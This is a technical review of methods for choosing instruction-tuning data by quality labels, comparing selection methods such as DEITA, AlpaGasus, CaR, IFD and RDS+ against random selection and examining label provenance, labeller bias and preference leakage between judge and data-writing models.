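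The selection gives each example a weight that combines DEITA's quality and complexity scores. It adds up the weights under each tag and raises the total to a power between 0 and 1, so further examples on the same topic add less and less. With a power of 0.5, a first example of matrix decomposition with a weight of 4 contributes √4 = 2. A second one with the same weight contributes only √8 − √4, or about 0.83. An example with a weight of 3 on an untouched topic contributes √3, or about 1.73, and goes in first. (The full method also passes weight between neighbouring parts of the tree.)

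The developer can therefore say that an example was dropped because the set already covered its topic, and can list the examples that covered it. If the tags are right, this explains the decision better than distances between embeddings could. But it does not explain why the weight was 4, which still depends on DEITA's opaque scorers.

### Where a label came from

For a human label, the record should include the guideline, its version, a code for the annotator, and every rating before averaging. In the study of diverging preferences, the reasons for annotators' disagreements could be found only because their separate ratings were available. The record should also note whether annotators saw a model's suggestion.

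When a strong model assigns a label, the record should include the model version, the exact prompt and the settings. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift when a prompt lists the same rubric levels in a different order or identifies them with letters instead of numbers. A note such as "Graded for accuracy by GPT-4" is therefore not enough to reproduce a label.

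*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a new version of the judge model may rank examples differently, so adding a constant to its scores will not always recover the old ones. It recommends having both versions grade a fixed set of examples first. If all the scores have moved together, the developer can adjust them. If the order has changed, the new version should grade everything again. If the new version can no longer tell the examples apart, the developer should not use its scores.

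A learned scorer's label is harder to trace. A developer can trace a CaR score to the language experts and their guideline, and a DEITA score to ChatGPT's rankings, but usually can't tell which of the thousands of training labels caused a particular score. The first version of Instruction Mining also had a less obvious source for its quality judgments. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in its evaluation set, so "high-quality data" meant data that made a model's answers more like GPT-3.5's.

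### A correct definition that missed the cut

One Dolly example pairs a question about what a bicameral legislature is with a Databricks employee's response, "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." ChatGPT gave the response 4.0 for accuracy, so the 4.5 threshold excluded the example.

ChatGPT's stated reason was that the response was accurate, concise and clear but could have included more information or examples, which is a strange reason to take off a point for accuracy. ChatGPT also gave 5.0 to "George Washington" alone as the name of the first US president. The two scores may still be consistent, since a definition may call for more detail than a name. Testing the stated reason would mean adding "such as the US Congress, with its House and Senate" and grading the response again several times, alongside a version with an equally long but useless addition.

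Anyone can see that 4.0 is below 4.5, but not why an accurate answer got 4.0. Instruction Mining would break its score into four terms without explaining any of them, though its scores in a similar case offer a clue. It gave the correct answer "Electromagnetic spectrum" a score of 0.918, worse than the 0.790 it gave a chattier response that explained its classification of a product review (lower is better). A tag-based method could at least show whether the training set already had enough examples about political institutions.

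CaR's scorer outputs no reasons with its scores, so the most useful explanation would be where its training labels came from. The guideline for those labels favored richness and warmth. A developer who had read it could predict, without running the scorer, that a bare definition would probably score badly.

### Engineers, auditors and contributors

An engineer usually wants to know whether the filter has a systematic fault, and reading explanations one at a time is a slow way to find one. A count by topic showed that the AlpaGasus filter removed 88% of programming examples (all but 85 of 718), compared with 82% of the whole pool. No explanation of a single score would have revealed this. An engineer can also plant known faults in a few hundred examples and check whether the labeller's reasons identify them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) counts a detection as correct only if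 the model gives the right reason, because a model can easily flag a document for the wrong one.

An auditor checking whether a dataset favours one group of writers, or breaks a provider's terms, mainly needs to know the origin of the data. A fluent explanation helps little if the auditor cannot repeat the grading. The version-shift study is a good example to follow because it released all 14,882 judgements with the model identifiers, random seeds and raw outputs.

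A contributor wants to know what would have made the example acceptable. "Add an example of a bicameral legislature" is useful advice only if adding one raises the score to 4.5, so the developer should test the suggestion before passing it on. If the score does not rise, giving the contributor the threshold and the guideline is more honest than repeating the model's explanation.

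## Whether highly rated examples make better training data

Imagine a training set that holds a thousand paraphrases of one question, each with a flawless answer. A careful labeller would give every example full marks, yet a model tuned on them would learn little beyond how to answer that question. The labels measure rated quality, which belongs to each example by itself. Training value also depends on the model and on the rest of the set. In the notation of the selection problem, the value of adding an example x to a set S is:

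value(x | S) = Q(S ∪ {x}) − Q(S)

The first paraphrase of an example may be valuable for training, but the thousandth has almost no value because the other 999 have already taught the model what it contains. Even the first has little value if the model could answer the question before tuning. *DataPrep-Bench* removes this gap between quality and training value by defining data quality as how much training on the data improves the model.

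### The argument for selecting by quality

The case for training on the highest-rated examples needs five premises:

1. The examples in the pool differ in how much they would teach the model.
2. The labeller can tell good examples from bad ones.
3. Examples with higher labels usually teach more.
4. Examples that are valuable separately are still valuable together.
5. The improvement is larger than the developer could get by spending the same resources on training with more random examples.

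Alpaca's examples clearly differ in value, since some of its answers are empty or contradict themselves. Other pools have less room for improvement. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five ways of choosing difficult examples. Most methods, including random selection, came close to full-data performance with half the data or less, and random selection was often the best. When a pool is this redundant, a developer can save time by discarding half of it, but doesn't need labels to decide which half.

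Even a poor labeller can help if the selection is strict. Suppose that labels and training values both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. The top 5% of examples by label will then have an average training value about 2.06 × r standard deviations above the pool's average, which is what random selection would give on average. For the top 1%, the gain is about 2.67 × r. With a weak correlation of 0.3, these gains are 0.62 and 0.80 standard deviations.

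This calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the highest labels, which it may not. Han and Huang ranked the examples in two datasets by difficulty (IFD) and by how much each example helps with related ones when placed in the prompt. Over the full rankings, the two measures correlated positively, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative. The relationship nearly vanished at the top of the rankings. On the first dataset, the two top-10% lists shared 10.1% of their examples, which is what chance would produce, rather than the quarter or so expected if the correlation had held evenly. A label that is informative about the whole pool can therefore be useless for choosing the best tenth of it.

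The assumption that the values of individual examples add up is also doubtful, and not only for paraphrases. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scores each example by how much it would help when added to a random set. If a developer then keeps only the top-scoring examples, the rest of the set is no longer random, so the scores become less accurate. In three of five instruction-tuning setups, a training set of half top-scoring and half random examples worked better than one of only top-scoring examples.

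### Four simple metrics under equal token budgets

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested which simple properties of an example predict its training value. They compared four:

- **Length** is the number of tokens in the whole example.
- **Response ratio** is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt.
- **Semantic density** is higher when the response uses rarer tokens.
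- **Alignment** is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

They sorted the examples by each metric, split the sorted list into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and tuned a separate model on each bin. With two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), four metrics and three bins, this took 48 runs. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out examples and had a judge model score its answers.

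Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its top bin gave lower perplexity than its other bins, and its judge scores were towards the high end in all four combinations of model and dataset. Alignment also looked promising on Natural Instructions, though the gap between its top bin and the others was smaller. On FLAN, however, its middle bin did best.

Alignment's success seems to have come from its overlap with response ratio. Of the examples with the highest response ratios, 48.7% were in the top alignment bin on Natural Instructions, and 49.2% were in the middle bin on FLAN. When Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the high-alignment examples barely changed the results for response ratio.

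Part of the reason is that a model learns mainly from the response, while the token budget also counts the prompt. If every example has a 200-token prompt and a 50-token response, a budget of one million tokens includes 200,000 response tokens. If the lengths are reversed, it includes 800,000. The high-ratio bin therefore gives the model far more to learn from within the same budget. That is useful to a developer paying by the token, but it doesn't mean the responses are better, and none of the four metrics would detect a false answer.

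A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a long response. On FLAN, 85.5% of the highest-ratio examples were in the shortest bin by total length, which means that many were brief requests with somewhat longer answers.

The study used one random seed and a random 10% of each dataset, and it covers only the early stage of tuning. The error ranges of the judge scores overlapped heavily, so the evidence comes mostly from perplexity. The study also did not include a run on a random mixture of the same size, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by selecting on response ratio instead of at random.

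### Self-scoring methods on two large pools

Most selection papers choose a few thousand examples from a pool of 50,000 to 300,000. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tried six methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples, and on some 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. All six are self-scoring methods, meaning that they need no stronger outside model. They include LESS and IFD, along with four others:

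- SelectIT has the base model rate each example from 1 to 5 and takes into account how confident the model is in the rating.
- Cross-entropy selection keeps the examples that the model finds hardest to predict.
- DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples farthest from those already chosen.
- ZIP looks for a set that compresses poorly, since repetitive text compresses well.

Each method selected 10,000 examples. The group also drew 10,000 at random five times, which shows how much results vary by chance. The table gives averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

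| Selection | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, worst to best of five | 51.64–54.01 | 57.04–59.26 | 52.79–54.35 | 58.52–59.55 |
| LESS | 50.79 | 55.50 | 53.52 | 53.81 |
| IFD | 48.69 | 55.13 | 53.08 | 57.43 |
| SelectIT | 51.79 | 57.99 | 51.15 | 58.72 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.59 | 54.02 | 54.10 | 60.39 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.45 | 59.58 | 52.06 | 59.70 |
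| ZIP | 52.89 | 58.76 | 54.59 | 60.50 |

Only five of the 24 results beat the best random draw, all by less than a point. If the methods were no better than random, we would expect about four to beat it by luck. Ten results were below the worst random draw, so some of the methods were worse than random selection. SelectIT, the method of the six most like a quality label, scored below the random average in every column.

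Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their test was weak. It pooled scores from different benchmarks, which ranged from about 32 to 83, so a consistent gain of two or three points would have been hard to detect. The spread in scores across random draws is better evidence. On OpenHermes it was more than two points, which is larger than many of the improvements that selection papers report from a single run.

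LESS and DiverseEvol may have been at a disadvantage. LESS needs examples of a target task, but the group gave it random examples from the pool. They also had to simplify DiverseEvol to fit it into memory, and it still took five to seven days on eight graphics processors. ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples.

The group concluded that diversity matters more than quality. When they grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each, the cross-entropy result rose by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. But all four methods they combined with clustering still scored below the random average. They also measured quality by difficulty, gradients or a small model's confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels from a careful grader.

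Choosing long examples from each cluster worked better, at least for Llama 3. The model scored 56.23 when trained on examples from OpenHermes and 55.51 with examples from WildChat, above every random draw. With Qwen2, the same rule gave results within the range of the random draws.

### Choosing 326,000 examples from 5.8 million

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a still larger pool. The Allen Institute for AI had built its Tülu 2 training set by deciding how much to take from each of about a dozen sources. Ivison and colleagues took everything from those sources, which gave 5.8 million examples after they removed duplicates. They then used each method to select 326,000 examples, the size of the original Tülu 2 set, and tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection.

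The method that did best, RDS+, doesn't rate quality at all. It looks for examples that resemble a small set of queries from the tasks the developer cares about:

1. A language model reads the example. RDS+ averages the numbers in its last layer over all tokens, with more weight on later tokens because these reflect more of the text. In an example with four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
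2. RDS+ measures the similarity between this average and the same average for each query.
3. The tasks take turns, each adding its best remaining match, until the selection budget is full.

The table gives the average over seven tests and the results on three of them: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) and AlpacaEval.

| Selection | Average | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
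|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 35.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| Medium perplexity | 41.3 | 13.3 | 86.2 | 20.7 |
| Random | 44.5 | 18.0 | 81.5 | 33.9 |
| Random, balanced by source | 47.5 | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| Similarity by a small embedding model | 48.0 | 32.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 |
| Tülu 2, mixed by people | 49.5 | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 |

About 71% of the pool comes from one source, OpenOrca, so an ordinary random sample is mostly OpenOrca. Drawing equally from each source raised the score of random selection by three points without using any labels. A selection method that beats ordinary random sampling on such a pool may only have corrected the imbalance.

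Most of IFD's deficit against balanced random selection comes from SQuAD, which scores an answer by how closely its words match a reference. Ivison and colleagues noticed in early tests that wordy but correct answers did badly on SQuAD, which may explain the IFD model's low score. Without SQuAD, IFD averages 38.9 and balanced random selection 40.8, which narrows the gap from twelve points to two. IFD also had the best AlpacaEval score in the table.

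RDS+'s lead over the human mixture likewise depends on one test. Without GSM8K, Tülu 2 would lead slightly, 53.9 to 53.5. RDS+ had eight GSM8K problems among its queries, while neither random selection nor IFD had any information about the tests. When the group replaced the queries with prompts from Arena-Hard, which was not one of the seven tests, RDS+ still averaged 50.4.

That result did not hold for a second pool, the 4.8 million examples behind the newer Tülu 3. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 76.1 when trained on 939,000 examples selected by RDS+ with queries from the tested tasks, but 67.3 when the queries were Arena-Hard prompts. It averaged 74.7 with balanced random selection and 73.3 with the official Tülu 3 mixture. RDS+ evidently needs queries that represent what the developer wants, and unrepresentative ones can make it much worse than random selection.

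A larger pool does not help every method. In a separate experiment, the group chose 10,000 examples for one task at a time, first from 200,000 examples and then from all 5.8 million. With the larger pool, RDS+ rose from 46.4 to 50.5, while IFD fell from 38.7 to 35.8. A larger pool offers more extreme scores to choose from, which helps if the most extreme examples are the best ones, as seems to be true for DEITA's scorer, but hurts if they are merely odd.

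### When selection repays its computing cost

RDS+ has to process the whole pool before training starts. By Ivison and colleagues' formula, this takes as much compute as training on a third of the pool, or about 1.9 million examples for Tülu 2. If the developer keeps only 10,000 examples, selection takes almost 200 times as much compute as training. If the developer keeps 326,000, selection and training together use enough compute to train on about 2.3 million random examples instead.

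At roughly the larger size, 326,000 examples, the benefit of RDS+ began to justify the computing needed for selection. Training on those examples gave about the same result as training on the whole pool, and larger RDS+ selections beat random selection by about two points while using less computing. Selecting with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of Llama 2 7B should cut the computing needed for selection by more than three quarters, and the results were only about a point worse on average.

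Two earlier studies reached more pessimistic conclusions at smaller scales. According to Ivison and colleagues, Yin and Rush (2024) suggest that common methods do worse than random selection once the computing they use is counted. That study used a fairly small pool, one target task at a time and a single pass over the data. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested whether selection strategies carry over from one pool to another and concluded that they do not. It selected at most 10,000 examples from pools of up to 200,000.

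### Grades and learned scores at scale

These large tests provide weaker evidence about quality labels than their conclusions suggest. Ivison and colleagues tested neither a strong model's grades nor a reward model's scores. Xia and colleagues left out methods that need an outside model because of the expense, though a cheap model can now grade a million examples for under $100. DEITA's scorers and DS2's model ratings had both beaten random selection on pools of about 300,000 examples.

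Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind AlpaGasus, ran a larger test of learned scorers in *MIG*. They used DEITA and CaR to choose 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tülu 3's official mixture and from the million in OpenHermes. Their own method, MIG, spreads DEITA's quality scores over a network of related topic tags and gives less weight to topics the set already covers. The table averages six benchmarks of knowledge and skills with three tests of open-ended answers, giving the two kinds of test equal weight.

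| Selection | Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 7B | Tülu 3, Mistral 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.81 | 57.32 | 48.51 | 44.34 |
| DEITA | 52.83 | 58.11 | 47.69 | 47.08 |
| CaR | 53.10 | 58.43 | 46.58 | 46.54 |
| MIG | 55.32 | 59.81 | 51.73 | 48.21 |

DEITA and CaR beat random selection with Llama and Qwen but lost to it with Mistral. They would have won with Mistral too if HumanEval had been excluded. On that test, Mistral scored 42.1 after training on random examples, 11.6 with DEITA's selection and 9.2 with CaR's. A shortage of programming examples is unlikely to fully explain Mistral's drop, because Llama lost at most two points on HumanEval with DEITA's selection. Mistral may have learned to format its code in a way that the test could not run.

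When all methods selected from the Tülu 3 pool to train the same Llama base model, IFD scored 51.08, below random selection, while both learned scorers did better than random selection. IFD's failure at scale is therefore a poor reason to dismiss quality labels. *MIG* also reports that its method did worse when every example had the same quality score than when it used DEITA's scores, so the labels contributed something beyond variety.

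But the gains are modest, and the random baseline is a single draw. On Tülu 3, DEITA and CaR beat the baseline by 0.8 to 1.3 points, about as much as random draws differed from one another in Xia and colleagues' experiments. The gains of 2.2 and 2.7 points on OpenHermes are more convincing.

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested a strong model's grades together with reward scores. Llama 3.3 70B graded the requests in Tülu 3 and in SmolTalk, another pool of about a million examples. For a trial, they took 100,000 examples from each and kept the roughly 80,000 with excellent requests and high response scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 48.33 on 14 benchmarks after training on these, compared with 48.07 for the unfiltered Tülu 3 sample and 48.88 for the unfiltered SmolTalk sample. Training on an unfiltered mixture of the two might well have produced a similar average.

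The filter had little to remove, since the model rated more than 80% of the requests good or excellent. It also changed the balance of topics. Requests for information made up 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk, but only 12% of the filtered set. After Djuhera and colleagues relaxed the thresholds to restore such categories, the average score rose to 48.55. The relaxed filter kept 808,000 examples from the two full datasets. Training on these gave a score of 51.62, against 51.38 for all of SmolTalk and 50.32 for all of Tülu 3. The filter saved data, but the main experiments include no random mixture of the same size, so they don't show that the grades were responsible.

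*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, reports a similar problem with filtering. Removing examples based on difficulty, or removing very short ones, made the results worse, which its developers attribute to less varied answers. They kept all 583,000 examples.

The best recent direct comparison of several kinds of label with random selection uses a small pool of data. In *RICO*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 15% of Alpaca, or 7,800 examples, and averaged scores across 12 benchmarks.

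| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 37.95 |
| Reward model's choice (ArmoRM) | 39.65 |
| ChatGPT's grades, following AlpaGasus | 40.42 |
| Random | 40.52 |
| DEITA | 40.65 |
| LESS | 41.89 |

A model trained on the Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded highly scores 2.5 points higher than one trained on the full dataset. Random selection gives a slightly larger gain, so the whole improvement comes from training on fewer Alpaca examples.

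The labels look better when GPT-4 judges open-ended answers. The group's own method had a winning score of 1.39 against the model trained on randomly chosen data, but only 1.23 against the AlpaGasus model and 1.24 against the model trained on data chosen by the reward model. This is indirect evidence that the labels improved the answers, at least by GPT-4's ratings. Their value may therefore depend on whether the developer wants better conversation or better exam results.

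### A ranking built from published results

Liu, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Take the essence and discard the dross*, tried to compare nine selection methods without rerunning any of them. They took the best result that each paper reported and calculated two ratios:

performance ratio = score of the model tuned on selected data ÷ score of the comparison model

selected fraction = number of examples selected ÷ number in the pool

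IFD had the highest performance ratio, at 1.75, followed by LESS at 1.57, Nuggets (which tests each example as a demonstration in the prompt) at 1.52, DEITA at 1.47 and AlpaGasus at 1.28. The group concluded that methods tailored to a particular dataset and model are the most efficient, though more complicated to use.

The ratios are hard to compare because the papers used different pools, base models and tests. The same 10-point improvement gives a ratio of 1.5 from a starting score of 20, but 1.17 from a starting score of 60. A method also looks better if it selects from a poor pool, because the comparison model is then weak. Using the best reported result favours papers that tried many settings. The figure for LESS is an estimate because its paper did not report the comparison needed to calculate the ratio.

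Yang and colleagues ran LESS, Nuggets, DEITA and AlpaGasus on the same Alpaca pool with the same base model, and the methods' average scores came out in the same order as their ratios. But the four were within 1.5 points of each other, and random selection beat AlpaGasus. IFD, which has the highest ratio, scored lower on average than random selection in all three of the large-scale studies that tested it. Ranking by ratio may fairly summarize results on small, uneven pools like Alpaca, but a developer with a million examples should not use it to choose a method.

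### Labels that estimate training value

A scorer could also learn to predict training value instead of rated quality. Yang and colleagues' method, RICO, estimates how much an example T would help a model with a test item S by placing T in the prompt:

contribution = (perplexity of S after random text − perplexity of S after T) ÷ perplexity of S alone

The random text has the same length as T, because a longer prompt tends to lower perplexity even when it contains nothing useful. Suppose the perplexity of the correct answer is 10 with no example, 9.5 after random text and 8 after T. The contribution is then (9.5 − 8) ÷ 10, or 0.15. RICO averages this over 1,020 varied test items.

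Measuring every Alpaca example this way would require running the model about 53 million times, not counting the runs with random text. The group therefore measured only a sample, labelled the examples with the highest contributions, and trained a classifier on 4,500 examples to recognise other high-contribution examples. This classifier is built much like the scorers that imitate human or ChatGPT ratings, but it learns from different labels.

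In the Alpaca comparison, RICO's selection averaged 43.37, nearly three points above random selection and 1.5 above LESS. On a dataset of 70,000 more complex instructions, training on the 5% that the same classifier rated highest gave 47.48, compared with 42.94 for the full dataset. That gain may not be due to the classifier alone, because on Alpaca a random subset also beat the full dataset. The contribution score also measures each example separately, so a thousand paraphrases of one useful question would all receive high scores.

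## How the choice of labeller shapes the tuned model

Two selections of training data can produce tuned models with the same average score but different strengths. A labeller approves some topics, styles and lengths more often than others, so the selected set has a different mix of these from the pool, and the tuned model reproduces that mix.

The loss pushes a model to match the proportions in its data. Suppose a fraction q of the training answers to some kind of request are brief, and the model answers such requests briefly with probability p. Its average loss on this choice is:

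−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q. If a labeller changes q, the model's habits change too, even if every remaining answer is good.

### A half-point bias against short code

Suppose a pool of examples includes 1,000 code answers with an explanation and 1,000 without one. A fair labeller scoring from 0 to 5 would give a 5.0 to 9% of each group and a 4.5 to another 10%, so a threshold of 4.5 would keep 19% of each. If the labeller instead takes half a point off every unexplained answer, those that deserved a 4.5 get a 4.0, and the filter drops them.

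| | Pool | Kept with fair grades | Kept with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without explanation | 1,000 | 190 | 90 |
| Code with explanation | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Share of unexplained code | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The bias halves the share of unexplained code in the mix. Among code answers, the unexplained share falls from a half to about a third (90 of 280). A model that matches this mix will explain its code about two times in three, instead of one in two, even when users only want the code.

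When a pool mixes sources, a labeller's preference for length can also become a preference for one source. In the pool that Pang and colleagues used for DS2, responses from WizardLM, a set of instructions generated with ChatGPT, are on average about 13 times as long as those from FLAN. A labeller that rewards detail would select far more examples from WizardLM, and the tuned model would learn WizardLM's topics and phrasing as well as its length.

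### AlpaGasus on coding and exam questions

ChatGPT's accuracy grades had a milder effect of this kind. The AlpaGasus filter kept 85 of Alpaca's programming examples, whereas a random selection of the same total size would have kept about 127. Chen and colleagues counted only examples that name Python, Java, C++ or C#, so these figures could omit others, such as requests for database queries.

The AlpaGasus paper links this loss to weaker coding. On the WizardLM test set, GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus model below the full-Alpaca model on seven of 29 skills, including code generation, and at least as highly on the other 22. However, the benchmark results for the same models do not show a loss in coding.

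| Benchmark, 7-billion-parameter models | All of Alpaca | AlpaGasus selection | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 33.01 | 33.76 | 31.89 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 25.87 | 26.03 | 25.88 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.69 | 12.20 | 11.59 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 40.86 | 38.78 | 36.93 |

The gain on HumanEval is less than one of its 164 problems, so programming ability probably did not change. HumanEval only runs the code, whereas GPT-4 could also mark an answer down for its explanation or for ignoring part of the request. The missing examples may therefore have affected how the model answers coding requests more than whether it can program. The model also solves only 12% of the problems, so it had little programming ability to lose.

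The largest change is the drop of about two points on MMLU. The model tuned on random examples dropped by almost four points. The 13-billion-parameter models show the same pattern, with scores of 47.89 for the full data, 46.12 for the selection and 44.98 for random examples. Most likely, the smaller dataset caused the loss, and choosing examples by ChatGPT's grades recovered between two fifths and a half of it.

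Gains should also be compared with those from random examples. On Dolly, the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on ChatGPT's selection beat the full-data model on all four benchmarks. On DROP, it scored 34.24, compared with 26.94 for the full-data model and 31.61 for a model tuned on a random selection, so only 2.6 of the 7.3 points gained can be credited to ChatGPT's grades.

### CaR's results by category

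Ge and colleagues trained CaR's scorer on language experts' revisions instead of ChatGPT's grades. They had three language experts compare a 30-billion-parameter model tuned on the data CaR selected with one tuned on all of Alpaca, on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test set.

| Category | CaR wins | CaR losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual questions | 7 | 0 | 3 |
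| Estimation | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Generic | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Role play | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Coding | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 8 | 20 |

CaR won 49 of the 70 comparisons outside coding and mathematics and lost five. In coding it won as many as it lost, and all three mathematics questions were ties. These two categories contain only ten questions in total, too few to rule out a modest gain or loss. Still, one would expect this pattern from a scorer that learned to give higher scores to fuller, better-presented answers, because presentation matters less when code has to run or a calculation has to be correct.

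In mathematics, neither model reached a correct final answer. The CaR model wrote out its reasoning and went wrong partway through, while the Alpaca model gave a confusing wrong answer. Ge and colleagues suggest that the scorer learned the experts' preference for detailed reasoning and favoured examples that contained it, and that the tuned model then imitated those examples. This is plausible, since adding explanations and reasoning was a large part of the experts' revisions. A direct test would count the examples with worked reasoning in CaR's selection and in a random one, then check whether models tuned on the two selections differ in the same way.

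The comparison may also be somewhat circular, even though people made the judgements. The scorer learned from language experts' revisions, and language experts also judged the result, using criteria that included informativeness and satisfaction. If both groups liked fuller answers, the CaR model would win some comparisons in which an ordinary user might have preferred a short reply. The human evaluation also had no random baseline, so it does not separate the scorer's effect from the effect of training on fewer examples.

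### LIMA against model-rated examples

Pang and colleagues compared human and machine selection by tuning the same models on LIMA and on 1,000 examples chosen by DS2. They repeated the DS2 selection with ratings from three models. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | LIMA | DS2, GPT-4o-mini ratings | DS2, Mistral ratings | DS2, Llama ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
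| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 32.1 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 59.5 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| BBH | 57.2 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 56.7 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 38.3 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| Average without TyDiQA | 53.2 | 53.4 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, DS2 leads LIMA by 4.6 points, nearly all of which come from TyDiQA. Without that test, the two averages are 53.2 and 53.4, and with Mistral 7B as the base model, both are about 47.0.

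The TyDiQA gap may have more to do with answer length than with language. The test measures how closely an answer's words match a short reference, so a long answer scores badly even if it contains the right words. LIMA consists mostly of long answers. In a separate experiment, Pang and colleagues tuned a model on the 10,000 longest examples from their own pool, and it scored 23.0 on TyDiQA, compared with 61.1 for a model tuned on 10,000 random examples and 23.3 for the base model. On the other four tests, the model tuned on the longest examples did about as well as the random baseline or slightly better. IFD's low score on SQuAD probably has a similar cause.

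The TruthfulQA score of 4.4 with Llama's ratings is also doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.5 before tuning, and 1,000 ordinary examples are unlikely to have taught it to get nearly everything wrong. The group marked the test by exact match, so a model that had learned to phrase or format its answers differently could choose the right ones and still fail. Mistral 7B scored 30.7 when tuned on DS2's selection with the same ratings, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.4 when tuned on 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. The labeller had an effect here, but only with one base model and a very small training set.

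LIMA and DS2 differ in their sources, writers and styles as well as in who chose the examples, so comparing them is weak evidence about whether people select better than models. Comparing the three sets of ratings is more informative, because all three cover the same pool. With 1,000 examples, the averages differ by 5.5 points. For budgets from 2,500 to 40,000 examples, Pang and colleagues report a gap of at most 1.6 points with corrected ratings and at most 3.8 with raw ones. The choice of rating model therefore seems to matter most when the selection budget is very small.

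At 10,000 examples, the three rating models also had similar effects on the tuned Llama model. With raw ratings, all three selections beat the random baseline on TruthfulQA by 9 to 12 points and fell about two points below it on BBH. When different labellers produce similar effects, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the rubric or the selection procedure. DS2's tendency to select unusual examples seems to be part of the cause. Choosing examples only by their distance from their neighbours, with no ratings, also raised TruthfulQA by five points and lowered BBH by two.

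### When related models label and judge

If one model chooses the training examples and a related model judges the results, the judge's scores may reflect the labeller's preferences instead of a real improvement. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns search and other retrieval systems, calls this circularity. It warns that the problem can arise even when developers and evaluators work independently, because a system may learn an evaluator's methods from its training data.

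The best measurements come from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that write training data. The researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B and tuned a separate student model on each one's answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other. Preference leakage occurs when a judge inflates a student's score because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

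For two writers, A and B, the measure starts with A's student:

bias(A) = (win rate with A as judge − mean win rate) ÷ mean win rate

The leakage score is the average of bias(A) and bias(B), the biases of the two judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own writer judges and 40% when the other writer judges, each bias is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%, so the leakage score is also 20%.

| Writers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
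|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% is like a student winning about 62% of comparisons with one judge and 38% with the other, so leakage can easily reverse a result. Because the measure compares the two judges, any preference they share cancels out, so the near-zero scores in the last row do not show that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly.

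Leakage was almost as strong when the training data came from a model trained on the judge's answers (about 19% to 22%). It fell to 8.9% when writer and judge were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from different series of one family. Mixing in data from other sources reduced leakage roughly in proportion, with no safe threshold.

These experiments are about writing data, but a labeller only chooses among existing answers. Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to labelling. They first tuned a model on data written by people, then had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of responses. They trained the model on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the same models had written the answers. Filtering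 a pool differs from DPO because a filter discards the rejected examples, but the result suggests that a tuned model picks up much less of a judge's taste from labels than from whole answers.

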